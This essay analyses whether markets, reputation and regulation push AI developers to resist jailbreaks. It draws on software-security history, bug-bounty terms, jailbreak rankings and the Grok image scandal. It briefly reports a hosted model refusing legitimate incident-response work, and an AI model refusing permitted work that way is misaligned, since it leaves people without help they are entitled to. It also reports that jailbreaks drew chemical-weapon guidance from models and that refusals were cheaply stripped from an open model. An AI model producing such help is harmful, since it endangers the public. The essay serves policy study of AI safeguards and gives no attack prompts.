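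An invented example shows why a deadline can be better than either secrecy or immediate publication. Suppose a vendor takes 20 weeks to fix a secret flaw, and the few criminals who know about it attack five customers a week, making 100 attacks. Immediate publication shortens the wait to eight weeks, but more criminals learn of the flaw and attack 20 customers a week, making 160 attacks. If a publication deadline leads the vendor to finish a fix within six weeks, while the flaw is still secret, there are 30 attacks.

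The example assumes that customers install the fix and that removing one flaw makes the product safer. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, doubted the second assumption. He argued that if a product has a huge number of flaws, removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another, while criminals can use the fix to locate the flaw. Later evidence was more encouraging. Anderson and Moore report that in FreeBSD, a free operating system, different people often found the same flaws independently. The rate of new discoveries in its unchanged code also fell over six years, as expected if fewer flaws remained.

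Investors also react to these announcements. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on the day someone announced a flaw in its product, and by more if no fix was available. These falls can't all have been permanent. Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, and a permanent 0.6% fall after each would have reduced the company's value by more than a third that year. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reports that Microsoft's share price was routinely lower on the days the company released its regular fixes, but the changes were small and brief.

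### Microsoft's change of course

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, and directed some of them to attack the White House website. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised businesses that had been hit by both to look for an alternative to Microsoft's server.

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo called "Trustworthy Computing". He told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The company took more than 8,500 engineers off their normal work for almost two months to train them and have them review the Windows code. Gates said this cost more than $100 million.

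The worms continued for a time. In January 2003, Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, six months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. Blaster appeared that August, about a month after Microsoft fixed the flaw that it used. Microsoft began releasing fixes monthly, required its programmers to follow a standard process for writing secure code, and in 2004 issued a Windows XP update that turned the firewall on by default.

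By its own count, Microsoft issued 24 bulletins about serious flaws in Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period. That number depends partly on how hard people look for flaws, but researchers were probably looking harder by 2003, so the code had very likely improved.

No new liability law prompted any of this. The worms interrupted paying customers' work all at once, and everyone could trace the disruption to Microsoft, whose server business faced competition from free software. The company also had the money for a long programme and a leader who wanted one. Code Red harmed outsiders too, but Microsoft might have done much less if they had been the only victims.

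The priority did not last. Microsoft broke up its separate Trustworthy Computing group in 2014. In 2023 Chinese government hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that proves a login is genuine, to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that a series of avoidable errors had let the hackers in and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

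One of these errors was that Microsoft had kept the key, created in 2016, long after it should have retired it. The company had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after the process contributed to a large outage, and had not yet built an automatic system. Customers get angry about an outage immediately, but an old key doesn't affect them unless someone steals it. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed activity records, which many other customers lacked.

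The Board found that Microsoft had drifted from the priorities in Gates's memo. Commercial pressure had probably weakened as well, because large organisations that keep their email, documents and logins with one supplier can't easily leave, and the hackers had read messages quietly instead of shutting down offices. After the Board published its findings, Microsoft again told staff to put security first and tied part of executives' pay to security. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so the Board will not check whether the second campaign lasts longer than the first.

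### From market pressure to legal duties

The US government concluded in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 that the market had not made software makers careful enough. It proposed a law that would stop them from using contracts to disclaim all liability. The law would also give some protection from lawsuits to companies that followed recognised methods for building secure software.

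Congress did not pass such a law under President Biden, who tried to use the government's purchasing power instead. Suppliers had to declare that they followed secure methods, and an order in January 2025 would have required them to submit evidence. President Trump cancelled the evidence requirement that June. In January 2026 the White House budget office ended the government-wide requirement for declarations and let each agency decide what to ask for.

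The European Union did legislate, through the Cyber Resilience Act, which has been in force since December 2024 and covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, give a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

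The main duties begin in December 2027. Products must then come with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act works mainly through these duties and fines, while separate EU product liability rules cover compensation for victims.

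These rules address several of the problems Anderson described. Shipping a product too early costs a company more if it has to support that product for five years. Reports to the authorities resemble the one kind of breach notice that Kesari found to have a clear effect. But most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products, which brings back the problem of evaluators who answer to the vendor. The reporting duties have applied for less than three months, which is too short to show whether they change how companies build software.

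The Act will cover only some AI models. It applies to online services that a product needs in order to work, but generally not to standalone services, so it may not cover a model that people use only through a website.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI developers face most of the conditions that led software makers to neglect security. They race to release new models, and most customers can't measure jailbreak resistance themselves.

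Slammer spread through computers whose owners had not installed a fix that had been available for six months. The developer of a hosted model avoids that delay because it installs fixes itself, which also makes disclosure safer. In the invented example, immediate publication led to 160 attacks because the flaw stayed open for eight weeks at 20 attacks a week. If a developer could block a published jailbreak in two days, there would be about six attacks at the same rate. This advantage is smaller when the same jailbreak works on other companies' models or on open-weight ones, which is a problem for any system of reporting jailbreaks.

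A company that can fix a service centrally won't necessarily do so. The intruders in 2023 broke into a service that Microsoft ran on its own computers, and the company could have replaced the old key at any time without asking customers to do anything.

Fixes are also less complete for models, because blocking one jailbreak may leave a slightly different one working. When a programmer corrects faulty lines of code, that flaw is gone unless a later change brings it back. FreeBSD's unchanged code could become safer over the years as people removed its flaws, but AI developers replace their models every few months.

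Anderson's arithmetic on software flaws applies here. Suppose a product has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, will find about 10,000 flaws but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from the inputs, but the argument holds with the corrected figures.)

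Anderson also suggests that defenders may be able to improve their odds with a single measure that removes a large class of flaws. For example, a better compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, might remove a common kind of memory error. Safety classifiers are meant to do something similar by judging whether an answer is dangerous, however the user obtained it. A developer that only patches individual jailbreaks still faces the odds Anderson describes, so how it spends its safeguards budget matters as well as how much it spends.

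Jailbreaks differ from most software flaws mainly in whom they harm. Most flaws harm the people who use the software, and Microsoft changed its approach when its own customers were harmed. A jailbreak gives users what they wanted and harms someone else. Botnets are the closer precedent, and computer owners never put much pressure on software makers to prevent them. Breach notices go to people who may do business with the company, whereas the victims of a jailbreak may not be the developer's customers and may never learn that a model was involved.

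Anthropic has done more about jailbreaks than one would expect from this evidence, which suggests that AI developers will do little unless governments intervene. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked many harmless requests from paying customers before any government had ordered it to. Microsoft's 2004 update to Windows XP is a partial precedent, since its firewall stopped some customers' programs from working and made their computers harder to use against others. But the firewall also protected the customers it inconvenienced, whereas most of the people Fable 5's safeguards protect have no relationship with Anthropic.

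## Testing whether customers reward resistance

If customers were willing to pay for jailbreak resistance, developers would have a reason to provide it even without pressure from courts or governments. Customers would pay for it only if they knew which models are hard to jailbreak and stood to lose something when an attacker succeeds. They would also have to prefer the more resistant model even though it may refuse more of their own requests.

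A modest increase in sales could cover the cost of stronger safeguards. In the earlier example, a developer with a private share of 5% would be $38 million a year worse off if it spent $53 million on safeguards instead of $4 million. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after computing costs, it would need $76 million in extra sales to make up the difference, or about 4% of its $2 billion in revenue. This doesn't count sales it loses by refusing harmless requests.

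### What buyers can find out

Software buyers once faced a market for lemons because they couldn't tell secure products from insecure ones. AI buyers are somewhat better off now that FAR.AI and others publish independent rankings of jailbreak resistance, but the rankings help only buyers who know which model a product uses.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), working with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It warned that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. One company it examined, Anysphere, built the flagship model for its coding tool Cursor on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news summary of the investigation,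 the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Cursor's customers could not have looked up that model's jailbreak resistance.

The committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from and a list of the AI components in each product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. Purchasing rules can influence a market, but these would mostly reward developers for not being Chinese rather than for resisting jailbreaks. The ban would not affect Grok 4.5, an American model that FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak in four of five domains.

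### Who loses when a jailbreak works

A buyer who knows that a model is easy to jailbreak may have no reason to avoid it. For example, a travel company that runs its customer support on the model loses nothing if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital.

Some companies that buy AI could also be attacked with it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A bank can't prevent such an attack by choosing a more resistant model for its own staff, because the attacker chooses which model to attack with.

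Banks could in principle pay developers to make every model safer, but each bank would receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a bank pays $1 million towards better safeguards, and this prevents $10 million of expected harm spread evenly over 1,000 companies, including the bank. The bank saves only $10,000, so neither it nor any of the other companies would gain by paying alone, even though the group would gain $9 million overall.

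### What customers do pay for

Customers have good reason to pay for protection against failures that hurt them directly:

| Failure | Who is harmed first | Does fixing it also protect outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The customer | Partly, because some defences also stop jailbreaks |
| Loss of the customer's data | The customer | Sometimes, but strict privacy can make misuse harder to detect |
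| Embarrassing output | The customer's reputation | Rarely, because a filter on one product leaves the model unchanged elsewhere |
| A jailbreak used against a stranger | The stranger | Yes |

The interests of business customers and outsiders overlap most for prompt injection. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers strengthen the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority a model gives to instructions from different sources. A model that reliably gives a web page less authority than its user is harder to hijack, and the same training makes some jailbreaks harder. A developer that improves the hierarchy for business customers therefore also protects some outsiders at no extra cost.

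They also recommend independent filters on requests and answers. A developer can reuse much of the software for these filters but must train them for each kind of danger. A filter trained to stop an assistant from revealing customer records won't stop it from helping with a chemical weapon.

Safety teams concerned about malicious users also need different evidence from customers concerned about prompt injection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, lists arguments a safety team might make: that malicious users can't get dangerous help, that monitors would catch them in time, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. A customer worried about prompt injection would ask whether an outsider can turn the model against a trustworthy user, and good evidence on that question does little to support those three claims.

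Customer privacy can conflict with protecting outsiders, because a developer needs records of requests to find attackers. Anthropic faced this conflict over its 30-day storage rule for Fable 5.

Customers can easily prevent embarrassing output without the developer's help. A travel company, for example, can restrict its assistant to questions about travel. This protects the company's reputation, but the underlying model is still just as easy to jailbreak for an attacker who subscribes to it directly.

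### Choosing cheap Chinese models

The House investigation shows what some large American companies care about when choosing a model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. *Bot Mutiny* also reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

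These figures show wide adoption but are weaker evidence of how much companies rely on the models. DoorDash counted a model family if it had cost at least $5,000 to run, so the 25 families may have cost as little as $125,000 in total. A downloaded model may also be used heavily or not at all.

The companies' reasons were cost, customisation and performance. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, concluded that companies will always ignore security to save money upfront. That conclusion is too broad, because Airbnb runs its versions on a US-based provider's infrastructure, which gives it more control over its guests' data than sending them to a service in China would. A company can take care of its own security and still disregard whether a model's developer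 can stop criminals from misusing it.

These choices also don't show that companies want weak safeguards. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A company that wanted to run and modify its own model therefore had to accept a worse one if it chose an American model. To measure what buyers would pay for jailbreak resistance, an analyst would need to see them choose between two models that were otherwise similar.

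Airbnb's choice of Qwen also gives criminals nothing new, because they can download the model themselves. But developers of hosted models lose a possible customer and have less room to raise prices to pay for safeguards. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so hosted models must compete with models whose only cost is the computing needed to run them.

Some buyers have a reason to prefer fewer safeguards. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the committees asked how to spare companies and security teams a choice between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. Hugging Face's security team faced this choice when a hosted model refused to help it investigate a break-in. A more resistant model is worth buying for such a customer only if the developer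 also gets better at recognising legitimate work.

### Rich developers with weak safeguards

FAR.AI found Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far easier to jailbreak than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lack of money does not explain the weaker safeguards, because Google could afford better ones. The defences that would have helped were also public, and the extra computation needed to run classifiers had fallen to about 1%.

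The difference also lasted from one model to the next. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models they tested. Both versions of SpaceXAI's Grok were weak. This suggests that some companies consistently give jailbreak resistance a higher priority. Developers have tried hardest on weapons and cyberattacks, so their safeguards are probably weaker in other areas.

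Anthropic, whose models have strong safeguards, has grown quickly. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a valuation of $2 trillion would be about 31 times the company's annualised revenue in July 2026, which implies revenue of around $65 billion. The safeguards evidently did not prevent this growth, but they may not have caused any of it, since Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models.

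A better test would measure how a developer's sales change after an independent tester publishes a surprisingly good or bad result on jailbreak resistance, while the developer's prices and its models' abilities stay the same. Developers release new models so often that these conditions may last only weeks.

### The race to release

Rolfes thinks Anthropic must win business customers quickly and become so embedded in their work that leaving would be almost impossible. If rivals have the same aim, a developer that delays a model to improve its safeguards could lose customers to them for years.

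Customers may be less locked in than this assumes. DoorDash said replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Customers who can switch this easily might come back once the delayed model is released. Even so, a month's delay would cost the hypothetical developer about $83 million in profit.

Whether the public would want the developer to wait depends on the size of the harm. Suppose safeguards need one more month of work, and that without them there is a 20% yearly chance of misuse that causes $2 billion of harm. Launching now adds about $33 million of expected harm, less than the $83 million in profit the developer would lose by waiting, so an immediate launch may be best for everyone. If the misuse would cause $20 billion of harm, launching now adds about $333 million of expected harm. Waiting is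 then better for society unless the delay costs customers more than $250 million on top of the developer's lost profit. A developer that bears 5% of the harm would still launch, because its share of the expected harm is only about $17 million.

A developer can escape part of this choice by launching on time with very broad blocking, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### When a rival's weak safeguards count

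Several developers' safety policies take competition into account. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism.

The full policy is stricter than the announcement's opening sentence. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system. It can then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" only if it

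- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

However, a rival's weak safeguards can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When an internal group reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The policy attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so OpenAI could apparently accept a weaker safeguard without announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

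Google takes a similar approach. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The corresponding paragraph of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) omits that statement, but Google now considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

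This reasoning is often correct for one developer at one moment, because attackers can switch models, but it causes problems when several developers follow it. For example, if two of three equally capable models cost $14,200 to jailbreak and the third costs $100, an attacker will choose the third. The developers of the two stronger models could let their attack costs fall to $150 without helping the attacker, and their models would still be harder to jailbreak than the third. But if the third developer later raises its attack cost to $14,200, the attacker can switch to one of the other two and pay $150. One company's temporary weakness has then made all three models less useful as protection, and the other two companies must both improve before the public benefits.

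An open-weight model could make the weakness permanent, because its developer can't recall it. Bot Mutiny reports that cutting the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. The model can build complete cyberattack programs on its own. A developer of a hosted model with similar abilities could argue that its cyber safeguards now add little.

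OpenAI moved in the other direction with its next major model, Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company placed the model in its highest category of cyber risk, which requires stronger safeguards. Astra could do more than earlier models, so OpenAI could less easily use the existence of weaker models as an excuse. The clauses may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole policy in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

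### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise certain safeguards whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which in that case "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

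Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the problem as one of collective action, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

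Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. And Anthropic might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, such as a standard for protecting model files from the most capable state hackers, which RAND had judged currently impossible to meet.

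That last reason is more about theft than jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, on its own and "at reasonable costs". It credited the old policy with pushing it to develop them. Its experience is therefore evidence that a firm requirement can lead a company to build jailbreak resistance even if its rivals have no such requirement.

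The new policy keeps part of that requirement. Anthropic still plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever other companies do. That minimum is modest because Anthropic has already built better ones and attackers keep improving. Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the whole industry, such as making even well-funded groups unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, but does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

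Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay if necessary to match them. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak protections. Anthropic would still make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, but it would not necessarily delay a release.

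Critics answered that a safety commitment is worth little if a company drops it when competition makes it hard to keep. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, but competitors and the public can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise.

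Promises that depend on what rivals do could still help if developers can check each other's behavior. Jailbreak resistance is easier to check than many other kinds of safety because outsiders can test any public model. An independent ranking might therefore raise spending more by showing developers how well their rivals' models resist jailbreaks than by attracting customers.

### Trust and copying as reasons to spend

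Anthropic also has commercial reasons to be careful. Rolfes describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and warns that safety failures could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. Banks and healthcare companies, which Rolfes sees as an important test for Anthropic, may be especially wary of a supplier whose models are known for helping criminals.

But Rolfes ranks computing power and energy as bigger hurdles than trust, and pairs trust with accuracy. Rolfes mostly has in mind failures by AI agents inside a customer's own systems. Rolfes also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can charge for. An investor following this advice might reward reliability and still object to safeguards that protect people other than the customer.

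Developers have a more direct interest in stopping competitors from copying their models, because doing so protects their sales. Competitors can copy a model through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that federal investigators found major Chinese developers doing this through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

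Some of this spending also protects outsiders. Identity checks that stop a competitor from opening thousands of false accounts make it harder for a criminal to replace a banned account. Slower copying gives defenders more time before an open-weight model matches the best hosted ones. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) raises the concern that copies lack the safeguards of the American originals.

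The overlap is limited because a copier may send millions of harmless questions, while a jailbreaker planning an attack may need only a few dangerous answers. A system that flags unusually heavy use will miss the jailbreaker.

### What customers add to the private share

Customers can make the developer bear a substantial share of the harm from prompt injection because they suffer that harm themselves. They probably make the developer bear almost none of the harm that jailbreaks do to strangers, unless they react to harm done to others.

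The invented developer would start to spend on safeguards only if customers reacted strongly enough to an incident to raise its private share of the harm above 2.5%. If the incident caused $2 billion of harm, customers would have to withdraw more than 5% of a year's sales. Withdrawing 1% would reduce the developer's profit by $10 million, which is 0.5% of the harm.

Customers who dislike refusals weaken the incentive to add safeguards, and they do so every year. Losing 1% of sales to false positives costs the developer $10 million annually, while losing 1% after an incident costs at most $2 million a year on average, because the chance of an incident is only 20% even without safeguards.

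Customers may help more by paying for equipment and staff that also protect outsiders. In the earlier example, a developer facing a fixed cost of $7 million would spend nothing on jailbreak resistance unless its private share was at least 8.4%. If its work on prompt injection and copying already covers that cost, the threshold falls to 2.5%. A modest penalty from another source, such as a lawsuit, could then be enough to make it invest in jailbreak resistance.

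## Testing whether reputation punishes failure

Customers who lose nothing from a jailbreak might still leave a developer whose models become known for helping criminals. For a failure to hurt the developer this way, someone has to find it and make it public, and other people have to judge it serious and connect it to the right developer. Customers, advertisers or investors then have to take their money elsewhere.

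The developer escapes the penalty if any of these steps doesn't happen. If each of the first four steps happened half the time, only one failure in 16 would give customers a reason to leave. Nobody knows the real chances, and they vary with the kind of failure. People who post abusive images made with a chatbot publish the evidence themselves, whereas a criminal who uses a jailbreak to plan a break-in tries to hide it.

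Reputational pressure can start before anyone is hurt, because a jailbreak can embarrass a developer as soon as a researcher demonstrates it. A lawsuit usually can't begin until someone has been harmed.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks and would benefit from better reporting terms, but much of their account is based on the public rules of reporting programmes.

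As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both paid bounties for jailbreaks that got their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To claim a bounty, a researcher had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and let the developer grade the finding against criteria the researcher couldn't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

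Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Under coordinated disclosure of software flaws, researchers could traditionally warn other affected companies privately before publication.

Anthropic has looser terms for cybersecurity. After the US government's order over Fable 5, the company opened an unpaid channel where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of that model without an NDA, tell other developers, and publish once Anthropic has agreed to the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous indefinitely, while a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed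 the fix.

Google offers a "thumbs-down" button and a form for reporting unlawful content, but neither lets users explain how a jailbreak works or guarantees a response. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, gave an email address for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

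### Why developers resist

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This is partly true, since close variations of a blocked jailbreak may still work. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if the full solution takes years, the people working on it would benefit from seeing the failures.

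Developers have a stronger reason to want secrecy while a jailbreak still works. If a researcher posts one on social media, criminals can use it until the developer blocks it. That justifies a temporary embargo, but it is a weak argument for permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works. A researcher can also report that a jailbreak existed, what it unlocked and how long the fix took without publishing the jailbreak.

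Developers may also fear creating evidence against themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove a developer was negligent. They suggest this may explain some of the silence, though a team could also ignore an email because it is understaffed.

A developer's interests can also affect how it grades the severity of a jailbreak. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are and set their own timetable for fixes. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor, while a researcher has a reason to call it serious, because serious findings earn more money and attention. Anthropic and several partners have published a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which both sides can refer to when they disagree.

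Outsiders can dispute severity too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the flaws found through the Fable 5 jailbreak minor and said rival models could find them without a jailbreak. A customer without security expertise could not easily have judged whether Anthropic was right.

### What a bounty pays for

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what several programmes pay. With the cyber channel added, the terms are:

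| Programme | Reward | Does it cover jailbreaks? | Who can take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Accepted researchers who sign an NDA |
| OpenAI, biology | $25,000 | Yes, for GPT-5.5 in one product, for about three months | Accepted researchers who sign an NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber | None | Yes, for Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA |
| OpenAI, general safety | Recent average of $250 | No | Outside researchers |
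| Google, AI products | Up to $20,000 | No | Outside researchers |

The two programmes that exclude jailbreaks do pay for prompt injections, as one would expect if commercial interest shaped the rules.

OpenAI's general programme had rewarded only six reports since July 2025. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but OpenAI doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting reports. It also requires a flaw to be reproducible at least half the time, although a patient attacker could use one that works much less often.

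A bounty with an NDA helps the developer fix a jailbreak, but it also keeps customers from learning how weak the safeguards were, which prevents bad publicity that might have pushed the developer to do more for safety. Suppose news of a serious jailbreak would cost the invented developer 1% of a year's sales, or $10 million in profit. The developer would then save far more than it spent by paying $35,000 for the report and the researcher's silence.

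### What an attacker might pay

Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. An analyst would judge how serious this danger is by comparing the bounty with what criminals would pay.

The bounty is only moderately attractive to an honest expert. If finding a universal jailbreak takes three 40-hour weeks at the $200 an hour assumed earlier, the work costs $24,000. To break even on average, the expert would need at least a 69% chance of winning a $35,000 reward, or a 96% chance of winning a $25,000 one.

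A criminal might value the same jailbreak more highly. It would be worth $35,000 to the Claude Code extortionist, by the earlier ransom calculation, if it raised the chance of collecting $500,000 by seven percentage points. But this is weak evidence of a market price, because the extortionist may not have collected the ransom demanded and might have succeeded without the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no sale price for a jailbreak.

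Buyers also won't pay more for a jailbreak than it would cost them to find one themselves. Grok 4.5 is cheap to break in most domains, so a criminal has little reason to pay $35,000 for a jailbreak of it. The most a buyer would pay for a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak is much higher but unknown. The risk that the developer will soon block the jailbreak lowers the price further.

Some attackers want jailbreaks for reasons other than money. According to reports that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Higher bounties could persuade more researchers to report the jailbreaks they find, but they wouldn't persuade such a group to sell.

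### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, including children. Citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated and shared at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

This was mainly a missing safeguard, because simple requests were enough. The company had also chosen to sell looser features. Grok's "Spicy" mode produced sexual material with fewer filters, and according to PC Gamer, Elon Musk said in March 2026 that Grok's image tool allowed anything permitted in an R-rated film.

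The episode is still a useful test because the early steps towards a reputational penalty all happened. The images were public, almost everyone considered them serious, and they came from a chatbot built into its developer's social network. If customers punish AI developers for harm to strangers, they should have done so here.

There is little evidence on how many users left. SpaceX, which now owns both X and Grok, reports their users together. Huxiu's *SpaceX即将上市 拆分三大业务并整合AI资产* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, puts the combined figure at 550 million a month. That total could hide a large fall in Grok's own users. The commentator pays for three chatbots and considers very loose moderation Grok's main advantage. One subscriber doesn't represent the rest, but the comment suggests that scandal may hurt this developer less, because customers who chose Grok for its weak limits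 have no reason to leave when those limits become widely known.

SpaceX told investors that features like these could cause a "user or advertiser backlash", but that warning doesn't show that advertisers left. Any fall in X's advertising would also be hard to attribute to the images, because many advertisers had left after Musk bought the network in 2022.

SpaceX also has plenty of income that doesn't depend on Grok's reputation. It sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and according to Huxiu it has agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Google for $920 million. A company that sold only chatbots would have more to lose from damage to its chatbot's reputation.

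Governments reacted more visibly than customers. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X responded by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October.

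The European Commission also began an investigation, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in December. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX ten months after the uproar began, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that New Mexico then sued Musk personally as well as his companies, alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff.

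Public anger led xAI to promise improvements, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform that June. The scandal's main effect may have been political, because it gave regulators and state prosecutors a reason to act, and they can penalize a company even if no customer leaves.

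### Failures that are harder to see

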